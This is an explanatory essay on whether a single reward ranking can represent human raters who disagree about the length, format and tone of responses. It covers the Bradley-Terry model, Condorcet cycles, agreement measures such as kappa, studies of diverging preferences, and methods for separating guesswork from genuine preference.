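# Preference diversity among human raters, and whether one ranking of responses can represent it

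## How human comparisons become one ranking of responses

A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. Developers improve it partly by showing people several responses (complete answers) to a prompt and asking which are better. These people are called raters, though many papers call them annotators or labelers. Developers usually pool the judgments of many raters into one score per response, which produces a single ranking from best to worst that has to serve for all raters. Yet raters often disagree about the length, format, grammar or tone of responses of similar quality, and much of this disagreement doesn't come from mistakes. Whether one ranking can represent these raters is partly a question about values and partly one about arithmetic.

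Suppose a user asks for a short note declining Thursday's meeting, and the model writes three. Note A is brief: "I can't make Thursday's meeting. Could you send me the minutes?" Note B is warm: "Thanks so much for inviting me! I'm sorry to miss everyone on Thursday, and I'd love to see the minutes afterwards." Note C is formal: "Thank you for the invitation to Thursday's meeting. I regret that I am unable to attend, and I would be grateful for a copy of the minutes." Each of 100 raters then ranks the three notes. The raters and the numbers are invented.

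| Number of raters (invented) | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A (brief) | B (warm) | C (formal) |
| 35 | B (warm) | C (formal) | A (brief) |
| 25 | C (formal) | A (brief) | B (warm) |

All three notes decline the meeting and ask for the minutes, and none contains an error. The 35 raters who ranked the brief note last may simply find it curt.

### From rankings to a trained model

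The usual way to turn such judgments into a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became the template, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model could follow instructions and generate responses to compare.

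The InstructGPT team then sampled several responses to each prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. A pairwise comparison is a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better, and a ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 of these. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. A rater who ranks the notes A, B, C contributes three pairs (A over B, A over C and B over C), so the 100 raters contribute 300. Pairs from one ranking are closely correlated, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one training batch.

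The labeling instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the team dropped the ties before training. To save money, the team also had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. In the example of the three notes, this would mean drawing one rater out of the 100. If that rater is one of the 40 who like brevity, the data rank A over B over C and don't show that the other 60 raters have a different favorite. Disagreement of this kind appears only across prompts, where a brief answer wins on one prompt and a warm answer on another, depending on which rater labeled each.

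The team used the pairs to fit a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to give each response one number. It is a language model with its final layer, which would normally produce probabilities for the next word, replaced by a layer with a single output. Its input contains the prompt and the response but nothing that identifies the rater.

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective in its common form:

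maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy produces, and r(x, y) is its score. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which training started. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy could drift toward odd texts unlike anything the raters judged, for which the reward model's scores mean little. If the reward model scores note A highest, training moves probability from B and C toward A for everyone who sends that prompt, including the 35 raters who dislike A.

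RLHF is now a smaller part of training than it was for InstructGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition September 2026) places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and illustrates it with a blunt reply and a warm reply to a person panicking about a presentation. Raters' judgments are therefore pooled at the stage that settles tone, where a common standard is hardest to find. Some newer reward models use written criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) combines a model that writes a rubric for each prompt with a second model that judges responses by it, but the training data are still pairs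 of responses with the preferred one labeled.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from pairs to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Most preference tuning, according to Lambert, uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference of their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

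The symbol σ denotes the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Training runs the formula backwards. The choices are known, and the computer looks for scores that make them probable. For each comparison the loss is

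loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response))

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible. With a gap of 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring response and about 1.31 if the rater chose the other. A run of surprising choices therefore narrows the gap or reverses it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this as ordinary logistic regression on score differences. It also gives a sober reason for the model's popularity: the loss is simple, and nobody need believe that it captures every source of variation in preferences.

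The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change them. A score therefore measures only how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt, not whether it is good. Even if all three notes are fine, one will still score higher than another unless the comparisons happen to balance.

Pooled judgments also can't distinguish raters who are inconsistent from raters who disagree with each other. If 73 of 100 judgments favor the same response in a pair, all the raters may lean toward it, with each choosing the other about a quarter of the time through haste or indifference. It is also possible that 73 raters would always choose the first response and 27 would always choose the second. The pooled data and the fitted gap of about 1 are the same in both cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan,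 Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the judgments but is not an input to the reward model. Its plainest example is the rater's identity, since developers combine the data anonymously. The Bradley-Terry model was originally a way to allow for noise around one set of scores, but in practice it also treats stable differences between people as noise.

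Some methods do not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the optimal policy for the objective above also determines the scores, up to a constant for each prompt. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

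The same assumption extends to full rankings. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, write the Bradley-Terry model in terms of strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores. When someone picks the best of several items, the probability of choosing each item is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all the items offered. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such picks, first the best of all the items, then the best of the rest, and so on.

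For the notes, strengths of 40, 35 and 25 for A, B and C reproduce the first choices in the table. The order A, B, C then has a probability of 40/100 × 35/60, about 23%, although 40 of the 100 raters hold it. The order A, C, B has a probability of about 17%, although no rater holds it. Everyone who likes the brief note best also likes the formal one least, and a single list of strengths cannot represent that pattern. Collecting more detailed judgments does not help much here if the model still has one score per response.

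### Four claims about what the raters prefer

Talk of "human preferences" over responses tends to run together four claims:

1. Each rater has a complete order of the responses.
2. The raters share that order.
3. The pooled judgments form an order.
4. Nearly every rater prefers the response at the top.

If all raters shared one complete order, the pooled order and the popular winner would follow from it, which may be why the four claims are easy to confuse. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. On that view, the shared order exists and only has to be estimated. If there is no shared order, each of the remaining claims needs its own support.

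Even one person's complete order is partly a product of the procedure. InstructGPT's contractors sorted responses into numbered ranks, so a contractor who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A had no way to record it. Asked about 36 pairs separately, the same contractor might well have given a circular preference like this one. In the example of the notes, we assume that each of the 100 raters has a complete and consistent order, but the table still contains three different orders.

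Raters' pooled judgments may not form a ranking even when each rater's own judgments do. In the table, every rater is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern known as a Condorcet cycle. A reward model trained on these judgments still gives each response a single score, and scores can always be ordered, apart from ties. Orderly scores are therefore no evidence that the underlying judgments were orderly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and no limit on the scores it can assign, a model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda scores, the average share of raters who prefer a response to each of the others. This is one of several rules for resolving such conflicts, and developers who choose that loss adopt the rule without any discussion.

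Without note C, the cycle disappears and the pooled judgments rank A above B: 65 raters prefer A and 35 prefer B. The top-ranked note is still the wrong one for more than a third of the raters. A reward model fitted to this pair alone would score A about 0.6 above B. Halpern and colleagues point out that even a small gap can shift a large amount of probability when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is weak. The model can then produce the preferred response almost every time, even if raters prefer it only narrowly.

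How much this matters depends on what the minority loses, which a comparison doesn't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. The pooled ranking may be clear and have the support of a large majority, but following it would still be a bad idea.

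In their InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labelers disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons, and they thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences. They suggested collecting several labels per example, which would at least show where labelers disagree. They also doubted that the average preference is always the right target when labelers disagree. They wrote that developers may want to give more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

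## How often raters disagree, and about what

Most projects have given only a small sample of pairs to more than one rater, as a check on quality. They usually report the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same response. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The figure was 72% in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% among the contractors who produced the training data, and 77.3% among a second group from the same vendors who had not taken a screening test.

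The summarization researchers also agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, no more often than their contractors did, so poor contractor training can't fully explain the disagreement. The researchers' agreement rate was about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained model, about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person, and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. An agreement rate depends on the pairs being compared as much as on the raters, and it tends to fall as the responses get closer in quality.

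Later figures are similar. Raters for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. For *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following with four raters per pair, agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

### Raw agreement and kappa

A raw rate means little until one knows what chance would produce. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment, an author and a rater picked the same text only 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. That looks dreadful beside 72%. But they were picking the best of several texts, so random picks would also have matched less than half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

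kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance is calculated from how often each rater gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If raters choose between two responses in shuffled order, the expected agreement is 50%, so InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement becomes a kappa of about 0.45. The same judgments can therefore sound respectable when reported as a percentage but rather poor as a kappa.

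Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. For *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), pairs of raters judged whether an output was acceptable and which of two outputs was better. Their agreement was 0.84 on the first question and 0.72 on the second, with half a point given when only one rater called a tie. People may share a standard of acceptability more than they share a ranking, but these raw figures can't show that unless we also know how often the raters said yes. Two raters who each accepted nine outputs in ten without reading them would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), with a kappa of 0.

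Like pooled scores, kappa doesn't distinguish inconsistent raters from raters who disagree with each other. Two different raters picked at random from the 100 who ranked the notes agree about A and B 54% of the time, about B and C 62%, and about A and C 52%. The average is 56%, which gives a kappa of only about 0.12, although each of these invented raters is perfectly consistent.

An average over many pairs also doesn't show how the disagreement is spread. An agreement rate of 72.6% could mean that raters split about 84 to 16 on every pair, in which case nearly every pair has a clear favorite. It could also mean that they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the other 55%, which would leave most pairs with no favorite. Distinguishing these cases requires data with several raters on each of many pairs.

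### Pairs on which raters take opposite sides

Two such datasets exist for open-ended requests that come mostly from real users, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgments behind both for *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four raters per pair. Each rater picks a response or declares a tie, and marks a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters per pair. Its raters read both responses but score each one separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

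The original HelpSteer2 release left out samples with high disagreement as part of ordinary data cleaning, so anyone who studied only that release would have overestimated how much the raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues put those samples back.

Zhang and colleagues count a pair of responses as diverging if raters chose opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. If four raters answer "slightly A, slightly A, tie, slightly B," the pair does not count, but it would if the last rater had answered "significantly B." In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. They also counted the pairs in which at least one rater significantly preferred A and another significantly preferred B. These are more common in HelpSteer2 (15%) than in MultiPref (11%), even though HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging pairs overall.

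Zhang and colleagues also report a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-point scale from "significantly A" to "significantly B," the penalty is 1 for answers one step apart, 4 for answers two steps apart, and 16 for answers at opposite ends. Disagreements only over how much better a response is have little effect on the score, so the low values must come largely from bigger disagreements.

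The shares of 39% and 24% depend on how many people judged each pair. Two raters picked at random from the 100 would disagree about notes A and B 46% of the time. The chance of at least one dissenter rises to 69% with three raters, 81% with four and 89% with five. More raters would probably have raised the share of diverging pairs in both datasets. But a pair counts as diverging even if only one rater in four dissents, so the 39% figure doesn't mean that 39% of raters dissented.

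### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the list consistently.

| Cause | What the raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail or explanation to give | 38% | 44% |
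| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings, and their arrangement | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Which valid reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output, which some miss or weigh less | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume in the user | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal against refusal | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
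| Safety | Refusals on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Refusals on the ground that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response, at 356 words, went through a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. The second, at 53 words, began by explaining that the choice depends on the person's taste. Zhang and colleagues classify this pair as a disagreement about verbosity, and either preference seems reasonable. A shopper with no idea where to start may want the list, while one who hoped for a quick opinion may find it tiresome.

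A HelpSteer2 user wrote only, "Pretend you are a postgresql server," which is a type of database server. One response introduced itself as a PostgreSQL server and described how robust and scalable it was. The other printed the line where a real server waits for a command. The user didn't specify which kind of pretending they wanted. In the example of disagreement over format, a user asked about the hot pots of Chongqing and Chengdu. One response compared them topic by topic (spiciness, broth, dipping sauces), and the other described them city by city.

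The causes overlap, so the shares add up to about 160% in each dataset, or roughly 1.6 causes per pair. The necklace responses, for example, differ in both format and length, and we can't tell from a rater's vote which difference decided it. The first row therefore doesn't mean that length alone accounts for 38% of the disputes. Some of the refusal causes are almost bound to overlap, because two concern the reason for refusing and two concern what the refusal was compared with.

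Agreement among the labelers was moderate. Kappa, which counted two labelers as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples are also small. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the shares come from the samples of 100 pairs or of 50, but a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 pairs and 11 with 50. The difference between the two datasets on format could therefore be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that length matters more than complexity, since the gap is wide in both datasets.

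Other differences between the columns probably reflect the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a refusal is a natural response, and its raters often disagree about safety and styles of refusal. The HelpSteer2 sample had no such disagreements. A developer with different users would probably see a different mix of causes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal inclination, and they estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of it. The content of the pairs, as shown in the table, supports their conclusion, since errors appear in a substantial minority of the disputed pairs (14% and 24%). However, the labelers could judge only how two responses differ and what people might reasonably think of the difference. Other evidence is needed to show whether a given rater chose the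 short answer from a settled taste for brevity or from a passing guess.

Earlier researchers had noticed that raters favor longer responses on the whole, and developers often treat this as a bias to correct. Zhang and colleagues found that individual raters frequently want different amounts of detail, which is consistent with an overall preference for length. If 60 of 100 people like long answers and 40 like short ones, the pooled data will show a preference for long answers. Removing that preference from the data won't reduce the disagreement between the two groups.

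### Twenty-five votes on each item

Four raters can show that a pair is disputed, but they give a poor idea of how opinion divides. A vote of three to one could easily come from a population split 90 to 10 or from one split evenly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 votes on every item. They started with queries that people had sent to a chatbot and kept 26,070 that allow many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time, in a collection called Infinity-Chat. Among the short English queries they sorted, open-ended ones outnumbered the rest by about three to one.

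For the human study, Jiang and colleagues took 50 of these prompts. They pooled many models' responses to each prompt, grouped them into 15 clusters of similar answers and drew one response from each cluster. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 responses from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. The researchers also formed ten pairs of responses per prompt, and 25 people compared the responses in each pair, which gave another 12,500 judgments. These raters could call either response much better or slightly better, or call the two similar. In all, 2,296 people took part.

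Jiang and colleagues measured the spread of the votes by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of raters who gave answer i, and the sum runs over the five possible answers. If all 25 raters give the same answer, H is 0. If each answer gets five votes, H reaches its maximum of about 2.32 bits. Most of the compared pairs had entropies toward the high end of this range, and on some pairs the raters split almost evenly among the five answers. On those pairs, about 40% of the raters preferred the first response, 40% preferred the second and 20% saw little difference. The ratings of single responses had a similar spread.

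Entropy can be high even when all raters prefer the same response, because the formula ignores what the answers mean. If 13 raters call the first response much better and 12 call it slightly better, the entropy is about 1 bit, although all 25 prefer the first response. The entropy is the same if those 12 raters instead call the second response much better.

When Jiang and colleagues wanted to pick out the most disputed pairs, they used another measure:

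disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half of the ties) / all votes

This measure does take sides into account, but it gives its highest value, 0.5, both when raters split evenly between the responses and when they all judge the responses equally good. A training method should probably treat these cases differently, but neither measure is enough to tell them apart without looking at the votes.

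The prompts and responses were also selected in a way that favors variety, so the spread doesn't show how much raters disagree on requests in general. They would presumably disagree less about answers to a question about the boiling point of water. Not every judgment on an open-ended prompt is a matter of taste, either. One item in the raters' interface asks for an advertisement for a car-cleaning service with at most 30 characters per sentence, and both responses contain a sentence that breaks the limit. A rater who counts characters may well vote differently from one who judges by charm, and the first is applying a rule stated in the prompt. The instructions also told raters to follow their intuition when unsure, so some votes may reflect very little preference.

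### Ratings and comparisons give different disputes

Whether raters disagree about a pair depends on how the question is put, as well as on their preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 pairs from Anthropic's data for training an assistant, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They recruited 33 computer science students and gave each pair to two of them. The students did the work twice, at different times and in a different order. In one round they rated each response alone, from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both responses and chose between them, or chose neither. The response a student rated higher counts as that student's choice, so the two rounds can be compared.

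| Result for two students judging the same pair | Separate ratings | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, including "neither" | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite responses | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Developers commonly prefer direct comparison because they expect it to be more reliable than rating each response separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear advantage. The students in their study gave the same answer slightly more often under direct comparison, but they also took opposite sides more often, since separate ratings leave more room for ties.

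Surprisingly, a student's ratings and the same student's direct choice favored the same answer on only 60% of pairs, almost exactly as often as two different students agreed under direct choice. Students look somewhat more consistent with themselves by kappa, which was 0.50 for one student across the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev also identified the items on which two students differed by 3 points or more in each round. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give somewhat over 0.1. Most of the sharpest disagreements appeared in only one format, although the same two students judged the same texts in both.

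This fits a finding by Bansal and colleagues, cited in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI raters. Someone who rates a response alone may compare it with an imagined ideal, while someone who sees two side by side may notice mainly where they differ. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two formats measure different things, but with two students per item, they can't rule out that much of the difference is inconsistency.

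The rating format may account for part of the gap between 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref's raters compared responses directly and HelpSteer2's scored them, and the students in their study also took opposite sides less often when they scored responses. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and raters. MultiPref used 189 people from the recruitment site Prolific, and HelpSteer2 used roughly 1,000 US-based workers from the company Scale AI. The two totals alone don't show which of these differences mattered most.

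Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared human raters with language models, inferring the models' preferences from the probability each model assigned to each response. Most pairings of models had a weighted kappa above 0.8, much higher than the students'. The response pairs that sharply divided the models barely overlapped with those that divided the students (overlap below 0.07). The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones might behave differently. The experiment shows why high agreement is a doubtful goal in itself, since a developer could reach it by replacing the students with models that disagree about other response pairs. It remains unclear whether a different group of people would have disagreed about different pairs.

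### Grammar, dialect and tone

The list of ten causes has no entry for grammar, dialect or tone, so a labeler would have to put a rater's objection to any of these under another heading, such as taste or errors. For example, the three notes differ mainly in tone, but they also differ in length, with 11 words in A, 21 in B and 27 in C. If a rater puts A last, a labeler could reasonably write "verbosity," although the rater may have objected to A's curt tone and not its length. Separating the two would require notes of equal length that differ only in warmth.

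Instructions to raters often affect how much grammar counts in preference data. The summarization team treated grammar as part of coherence and told raters that a summary being understandable matters more than it being free of grammar errors. For news articles, they asked raters to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences run, because the reference summaries were originally bullet points. Rules like these prevent some disagreements, so if raters who follow them seldom disagree about grammar, this may reflect the rules more than a shared taste.

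Recruiting raters from similar backgrounds can hide disagreement. The raters for *HREF* were native English speakers from the US, the UK and Canada with at least a bachelor's degree. Jiang and colleagues required English as a first language, and about 85% of their raters came from the same three countries. A construction that is ordinary in Indian or Nigerian English may look like a mistake to most people in such a pool. Their votes would then agree, and a response containing the construction would lose with no recorded disagreement.

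## Separating a difference of preference from error and guesswork

A count of votes shows how raters split on a pair of responses but not why. If 100 raters split 60 to 40, each may have a 60% chance of picking the first response, or they may form two camps with fixed and opposite preferences. With one anonymous vote per person, even 10,000 votes wouldn't distinguish these cases, because both would still produce a split of about 60 to 40.

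Asking the same raters again helps separate a difference of preference from guesswork. If every rater picks the first response 60% of the time, each gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If instead 60% of raters always prefer the first response and the rest always prefer the second, each rater gives the same answer every time. Two different raters drawn at random agree about 52% of the time in both populations, so agreement between raters can't distinguish them.

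### What a repeated question reveals

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this comparison into a formula. Count a vote for the first response as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, and imagine each rater's average vote over many repetitions. Persistent disagreement is the variance of these averages across raters, and it equals

2 × (chance that two raters disagree − chance that one rater gives two different answers)

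This is 2 × (0.48 − 0.48) = 0 for the identical raters and 2 × (0.48 − 0) = 0.96 for the two camps.

A 60-40 split can also come from people with no preference. If 20 raters always choose the first response and 80 see no difference and toss a coin, the expected result is again 60 to 40. Asked the same question twice, these raters would repeat their answer 60% of the time on average. The split and the average repeat rate would be the same if half the raters chose the first response 80% of the time and the other half chose it 40% of the time. A "no preference" button would distinguish the two populations, because 80 raters would press it in the first and none would in the second.

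Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeating questions and also offering a "no preference" option makes it possible to recover the overall leaning, the persistent disagreement and the share of answers without a preference. InstructGPT's training data are of little use for separating these three, because most comparisons had one label and the team dropped the ties. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarizes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who also argue that two-way choices from mixed groups are not enough. They propose having raters rank three or more responses, which can reveal the different groups among the raters.

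The proof about repeated questions assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once that rater's leaning is accounted for. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make guesses look like settled preferences. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, which doesn't include this effect of memory.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether raters' answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no preference on the matter. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid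 looking ignorant.

In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case, in which people construct a preference when asked for one, as they often do, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose one option but give the other a higher score, or judge a treatment differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish both cases from measurement faults and from genuine preferences.

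| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Test | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task demands an answer | Ask the same question later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever stands out at the time | Ask the same question in other words | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention, confusion about the task, or a different reading of the question | Reverse the order; look for illogical scores; interview raters | Fix the question or screen the raters |
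| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, though perhaps not yet settled | Check stability over time and wording, actual choices and related attitudes | Train on it, and allow for several views |

The boundary between a non-attitude and a constructed preference is blurry. When a rater gives different answers to the same question, Ghafouri and colleagues look at the content to decide which it is. They suspect a non-attitude if they can't think of any reason to care about the question, and a constructed preference if the response is good by one standard and bad by another.

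An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some reason to take constructed preferences seriously. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices. Four times for each person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a sensible explanation of the link between Lucifer and the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

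However, missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was a guess. The page showed a single response with no letter beside it, so people needed a good memory for unfamiliar text to notice the change. Some people's justifications still matched the response they had originally chosen. Wu measured whether people noticed the swap, not whether they would make the same choice again.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

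Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. Among 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But in 70 of those 136 pairs the responses differed, so one may have deserved a higher score. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were all the same, and the scores were 35 points apart on average.

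The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rater scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

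Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of what people could care about. They labeled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. But they did not require the earlier conversation to match, and a rater may reasonably score a cheerful offer of help lower in the middle of a conversation than at the start.

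In PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that around 100 people had scored, and judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. On these three, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

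The wording probably mattered, since the average scores for the reactor prompts were 80 and 65. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater could see a difference between "rapidly increase reactivity" and "maximize reactor power output." No one scored an identical prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much scores vary when the wording stays the same.

For the other four pairs, the researcher expected raters to score one prompt as more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In 7.9% of cases, raters scored the other prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes, but allow that some may reflect unusual values.

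Their most striking result comes from dividing the PluriHarms raters by consistency. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores of the same size

They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. But in their detailed results, the 13.19 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm scores, and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

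To count the flips, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure would match the combined total of 28 if there were about 150 prompts. In that case, keeping only the more consistent half would flip about 11% of the verdicts.

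The ratio is also a doubtful measure of guesswork. A rater who scores every prompt about weapons at 100, including a question about medieval swords, has no variance within the theme and looks perfectly consistent. A rater who gives the sword question 5 and a request for bomb-making instructions 100 looks inconsistent, though these scores are easier to defend. Filtering by this ratio could remove careful raters along with careless ones, and might make the remaining group stricter without making it more reliable.

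These experiments don't show how stable people's tastes in length, format or tone are. PluriHarms is about harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues are most worried about value judgments and unfamiliar questions. They expect preferences to be steadier when people compare two concrete responses of clearly different quality. But raters who disagree about style are often comparing responses of similar quality.

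### When raters answer different questions

Suppose two raters must say which of two notes is more "helpful." One takes this to mean quick to read and picks the brief note A. The other takes it to mean good for relations with the host and picks the warm note B. Each would pick the same note again next week, with the notes in either order. A researcher relying on a retest would therefore conclude that the raters have opposite preferences, although they may agree that A is quicker to read and B is friendlier.

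The same question can measure different things in different people, which Ghafouri and colleagues call measurement non-invariance. Consistency checks miss it because each rater applies their own interpretation consistently. To detect it, they suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups that agree on related questions respond differently to this one. The remedy is a clearer question, with examples and separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Training a separate model for each interpretation of "helpful" would preserve the fault in the questionnaire.

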